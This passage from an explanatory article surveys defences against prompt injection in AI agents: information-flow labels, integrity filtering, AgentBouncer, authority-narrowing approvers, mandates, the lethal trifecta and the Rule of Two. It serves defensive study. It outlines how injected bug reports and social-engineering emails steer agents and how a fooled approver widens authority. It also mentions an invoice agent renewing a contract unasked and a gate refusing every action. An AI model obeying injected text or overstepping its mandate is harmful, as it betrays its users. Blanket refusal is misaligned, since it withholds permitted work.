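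By late 2026, these ideas had moved from research into some developer tools. On 20 May, Microsoft released FIDES as part of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), the framework attaches integrity and confidentiality labels to every piece of content and automatically carries them through tool calls. Microsoft also says that most agents in production rely on a defensive system prompt or a handwritten allowlist. Microsoft has a product to promote, but its claim is consistent with the weak defaults Mellafe Zuvic found in other toolkits.

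Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* presents labels as a way to let agents work with less supervision. It recommends assuming that a model's mistake or an injection can cause anything a user's prompt can. Developers still have to decide which sources to trust and which tools to restrict, and the framework can't make those decisions correctly for every application.

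GitHub offers a simpler protection, called *integrity filtering*, for agents in its automated workflows. GitHub rates each issue, pull request and comment by its author's relationship to the project and by whether the content is already in the main branch. A gateway removes anything rated below the operator's chosen level before the model receives it, and logs what it removed. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* suggests a strict level for agents that update documentation. A looser level excludes anonymous first-time accounts but admits regular contributors.

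This kind of filtering would block the route Meged used, in which a stranger files a bug report and the agent reads it. But a project that wants an agent to sort strangers' bug reports has to let those reports through, and the filter then doesn't control how they affect the agent. FIDES is more flexible because an agent can store a stranger's report in a variable and still work with it.

Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review rely on a model's judgement instead of labels. Labels would be hard to add without making these agents much less useful, because they constantly read files, error messages and documentation to decide what to do next. A planner that couldn't read any of this text would struggle to fix an unfamiliar bug, but letting it do so would mean labelling most of its later actions U.

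## What can be left to the model's judgement

Fixed plans and labels work badly for coding agents because users rarely say what the work will involve. Someone who asks an agent to "tidy up the project" hasn't said which files are clutter, whether old branches count, or whether the agent may permanently delete anything. A developer who writes the policy in advance knows even less about what the user will want. This is the main objection, and a strong one, to taking trust decisions away from the model.

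### Where fixed rules go wrong

*Sapien* (2026) describes the problem for a general assistant that can send money. The same payment may be a proper refund in one task and theft in another, where the user only wanted a summary of their inbox, but a fixed policy has to either permit or forbid both.

More detailed rules can still be too strict for one task and too loose for another. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) discusses a payment rule from CaMeL that requires the recipient to come from the user. If the user asks the agent to pay a supplier's bill and the account details are in the invoice, the rule blocks a legitimate payment. If the user asks it to pay Joe back for some flowers, the agent may look up the price online, where text written by a stranger can inflate it. The rule allows the inflated payment because the user named Joe. A developer could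 add a limit on the amount, but would have to foresee every tool-call argument that might matter in every task.

Some of an agent's needs only become clear during the work. In another of Xiang and colleagues' examples, a developer asks an agent to find out why a service keeps crashing. The evidence is in a log outside the project, and the agent can't tell which files to read or change next until it has read that log.

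An action can also satisfy every rule and still be wrong. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes a hypothetical invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The policy may permit the supplier and the amount, but nobody asked the agent to enter into a contract. An employee would probably recognise the renewal as a new commitment and ask someone first.

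Fixed plans may reduce an agent's usefulness more than benchmark results suggest. According to Xiang and colleagues, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require a change of plan or policy partway through, and real work probably needs such changes more often.

*Sapien* would have a model write each task's policy from the user's request and the tools' documentation. But *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) objects that such a policy isn't guaranteed to grant only the necessary permissions, and the model would have to guess which ones a request like "tidy up the project" needs.

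### What a model's judgement adds

Joos and Pradel (2026) tested *AgentBouncer* with and without a model's judgement. AgentBouncer checks a coding agent's *system calls*, the requests that programs make to the operating system, for example to open or delete a file. It can therefore block a harmful deletion inside a tool that otherwise works as described. Fixed rules decide the common cases, and a model judges the rest by how necessary the call is for the task and how safe it seems.

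| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, of 340 | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 71.5% |
| AgentSpec (hand-written rules) | 28.8% | 63.5% |
| AgentBouncer's fixed rules, denying everything else | 0% | 8.2% |
| AgentBouncer with the model | 10.6% | 72.9% |

The model decided an average of only 7.8 of the 28,167 calls per task, but without it the agent could do almost nothing. AgentSpec shows how hard it is to write rules for these decisions by hand. One rule refused every Python command, which stopped many attacks but also obstructed ordinary work. Overall, the rules still let through 89% of the attacks from malicious tools.

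The fall to 8.2% makes fixed rules look worse than they are. AgentBouncer's rules didn't let the agent write to the project it was supposed to repair, and any sensible policy for a coding agent would. Joos and Pradel reply that a profile loose enough for every task would also permit harm. For example, one task may require a change to the shell's startup file, while in another the same change could install an attacker's code.

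### Narrowing and widening authority

A product can use a model's judgement without letting the model decide how much authority the agent has. Let P be the set of actions that the fixed policy permits, and J the set that the model approves. The harness can combine them in two ways:

both must agree: allowed = P ∩ J

either is enough: allowed = P ∪ J

If an attacker fools the model into approving everything, J contains every possible action. If the policy and the model must both approve an action, the allowed set becomes P, and the agent has the same authority it would have with no model. If approval from either is enough, the agent can do anything the harness can do. A model that can only narrow authority may therefore fail to prevent harm within the policy, but it can't make the harness allow actions outside the policy.

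AgentBouncer mostly follows the looser arrangement, since the model can allow calls that the fixed rules don't cover. The rules stopped all 340 attacks when used alone, so the 36 attacks that succeeded when the model could also approve calls all depended on its approval (in two cases, through a stored earlier approval that covered too much). Most of the 36 did nothing plainly harmful. For example, an attack might read a possibly sensitive file without sending it anywhere. But the attacks came from a fixed set, and an attacker who adapted might get worse actions approved.

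Narrowing can also make the agent useless, because P ∩ J is empty if the model refuses everything. In *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (Shu, 2026), a learned gate ended up denying every action, and the agent completed 35.1% of tasks under attack, compared with 80.6% without the gate. The study also tested a fixed check that an action's authorisation still held when the action ran. This check did not change task completion or the attack success rate, which stayed at 1.6% because an attacker's action can have valid authorisation.

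Narrowing also can't help when P is too small for the job. The agent investigating the crash needs to read a log that the policy doesn't cover, and good judgement within P can't give it access, so either somebody has to widen P or the agent has to stop.

### Screening inside a sandbox and granting exits from it

An approver that screens commands inside a sandbox narrows authority, because the sandbox still confines any command the approver wrongly allows. Claude Code's classifier works this way when the user adds a sandbox that the classifier can't open. Without such a sandbox, P is roughly everything the user's account can do except what the user's fixed rules forbid. If the classifier is then fooled, the agent regains most of the user's authority, so the guarantee protects against almost nothing.

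An approver that can let an agent act outside its sandbox, as Codex's Auto-review does, widens the agent's authority. These requests would otherwise go to the user, who is entitled to extend their own agent's authority. A model can only estimate what the user would want, sometimes from text that an attacker wrote.

A developer can limit this risk by setting a ceiling on what the approver may grant. In *APPA* (2026), a person, a rule or a model may approve exceptions, but only within a mandate that someone declared beforehand. If M is the set of exceptions in the mandate, then:

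allowed = P ∪ (J ∩ M)

The model can add to P only from M, so even if it approves everything, the agent gets no more than P ∪ M. The safety of the arrangement therefore depends on choosing M well. For the crash investigation, M could include reading log files on that machine but exclude sending their contents anywhere.

OpenAI advises Codex users to adjust the sandbox if the reviewer gets too many routine requests, instead of teaching the reviewer to approve them. For example, they can add one particular folder or allow the exact command that runs the project's tests. This turns a repeated judgement into a rule that someone can inspect.

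Developers can also limit what the model reads. Xiang and colleagues would have it judge a short, structured description of a proposed change instead of a web page or an email. AgentBouncer's results suggest that this helps. Its model never received tool outputs, but attackers could influence it through the task description. Attacks that used the task description succeeded 14.1% of the time, compared with 7.1% for the others. The two groups differed in other ways, so this may not explain the whole gap.

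In *ActGov* (2026), the model has an even smaller role. It supplies facts that the rules need, such as whether an argument came from the user or an email, and code makes the decision. A fooled model could supply a false fact that lets an action past a rule, but the agent still couldn't exceed the permissions for its task.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

All of this depends on choosing P well. A developer who can't list every safe action can still restrict which powers an agent holds at the same time. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. EchoLeak depended on all three, so removing any one of them would have stopped it.

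Willison's warning is mainly for people who connect tools from different vendors. Each vendor can secure its own product, but none controls how users combine them. A single email tool can have all three parts of the trifecta, since it reads private messages, receives text from strangers and can send replies.

Code can enforce the restriction. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) proposes a fixed filter that removes combinations of permissions that would complete the trifecta. In its example, an agent with access to a company's model weights is asked to look up a software flaw online. The request is harmless, but an agent that can reach both the weights and the internet could leak the weights, so the company might forbid that combination.

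The trifecta covers only data theft. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends it to other kinds of harm. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it can access sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three shouldn't act without supervision.

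The office assistant has all three, because it reads shared notes, searches the user's files and sends email. Its developer could remove one in several ways:

| Property the developer restricts | How the assistant would work | Harm that could remain |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | It reads only notes by trusted authors | It sends the wrong file by mistake |
| Private data | It can't search the user's files | A stranger makes it send false messages |
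| External communication | It emails only known recipients, or asks first | A false summary misleads the user |

The last column shows the main criticism of the rule. Meta's first diagram labelled agents with two of the properties as safe. Critics, including Willison, objected that an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. Meta changed the label to "lower risk". One of the rule's authors also explained that an agent without access to sensitive systems should only be able to change things that don't matter much. That makes the rule more consistent, but the developer has to decide which systems matter.

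Meta doesn't claim that the rule is sufficient, and lists the agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges and misinformation among the remaining problems. The rule is practical because a developer can apply it before knowing what users will ask for. An agent can also change its powers during a session. For example, it can research on the web first, then lose its outside connection before it opens private data.

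For agents that need all three properties, Meta prefers human approval but plans to research using other AI agents as supervisors. A supervising model would decide when an agent may use the power that completes the dangerous combination. That decision widens the agent's authority, so it should have a mandate too.

### How far OpenAI agrees

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) observes that successful attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the kind of deception that works on people. In its example, which outside researchers reported in 2025, an email that looked like routine office correspondence asked the assistant to submit an employee's details, and the attack worked in half of the tests. OpenAI argues that filters usually miss such attacks because recognising them is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context.

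*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) supports this. It tested two of Meta's detectors on 8,400 emails, where half of the variants were neutral and half included a clause that asserted authority. The detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The test was hard because the emails deliberately omitted the usual attack phrases and because a claim of authority may be true.

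OpenAI proposes designing the system so that manipulation does limited damage even when it works. It compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The worker's employer expects some customers to deceive the worker, so its software limits the size of refunds and flags suspicious messages. OpenAI recommends asking what controls would apply to a person in the agent's position, then building those.

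OpenAI looks for paths from a *source*, through which an attacker can influence the agent, to a *sink*, a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. In ChatGPT, a control called Safe Url detects when the assistant is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way.

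OpenAI accepts that some attacks will fool the model and that controls outside the model have to limit the harm. But it relies on the model more than it would under a strict separation. It says most attacks it knows of fail because safety training makes the agent refuse, and it expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person. Safe Url also leaves some decisions to users, who may confirm out of habit.

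OpenAI's enterprise guide, published five months later, is firmer. It says a model's review should never be the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically. Auto-review fits this advice only if another control, such as a restricted credential or a limit at the receiving service, still applies after the reviewer approves an exit.

### Sorting the assistant's decisions

The guide also suggests how to sort an agent's actions. A company should consider what the agent can reach, whether anyone can reverse the effect, and how much the agent can complete before someone else has to decide. Adding the question of whether a rule can express the decision gives a reasonable division of work for Bob's document:

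| Decision | Reversible? | Reach | Can a rule express it? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the notes and search the project folder | Yes, nothing changes | The user's own files | Yes | Code |
| Pick the document Bob asked for | Until the email goes | One folder | No | Model |
| Let text in the notes authorise an action | Depends on the action | Every tool the assistant has | Yes, never | Code |
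| Email an address that the user typed or has in their contacts | No | One known person | Yes | Code, though a model may stop it |
| Email a new address from the notes | No | Anyone | Only that the address is new | Person |
| Write the email's text | No, once sent | The recipient | Mostly not | Model |

Code makes the decisions that can be written as rules, because its result doesn't depend on how persuasive the notes are. The model picks the document because that requires interpreting the notes, and the folder limits how much harm a bad choice can do. If the folder contains files that Bob shouldn't have, code should also check his access, or the user should confirm the attachment.

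A person decides whether to email the new address because the email is irreversible and could reach anyone, and because the decision requires a fact that neither the rules nor the model has. The user's approval should cover that exact email. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) distinguishes this from approving the next email whatever it contains, which could let an attacker's email go out instead if it came first.

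A person also has to clarify some ambiguous requests, even if the stakes are low. Xiang and colleagues give the example of summarising "urgent" emails. Even a perfect model couldn't know whether the user means emails with a deadline today or emails with a certain label. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* makes a similar point about deleting every .tmp file in a project, which is safe only if the user doesn't need any of them.

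A request such as "tidy up the project" is easier to delegate if the developer limits what the agent can do. Code could let the agent move files into a holding folder but not erase them, and block changes to files that start programs or control live systems. The model could then decide what counts as clutter, because the user could restore the files if it chose badly or a stranger's text misled it. Permanent deletion would need the user's approval, which could cover the whole list at once.

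This doesn't help with work that is irreversible by nature, such as paying a supplier whose details are only in the invoice. It also doesn't help when the agent runs overnight and nobody can answer a question. In the overnight case, the office assistant can save the email to the new address as a draft, and Bob gets his document in the morning.
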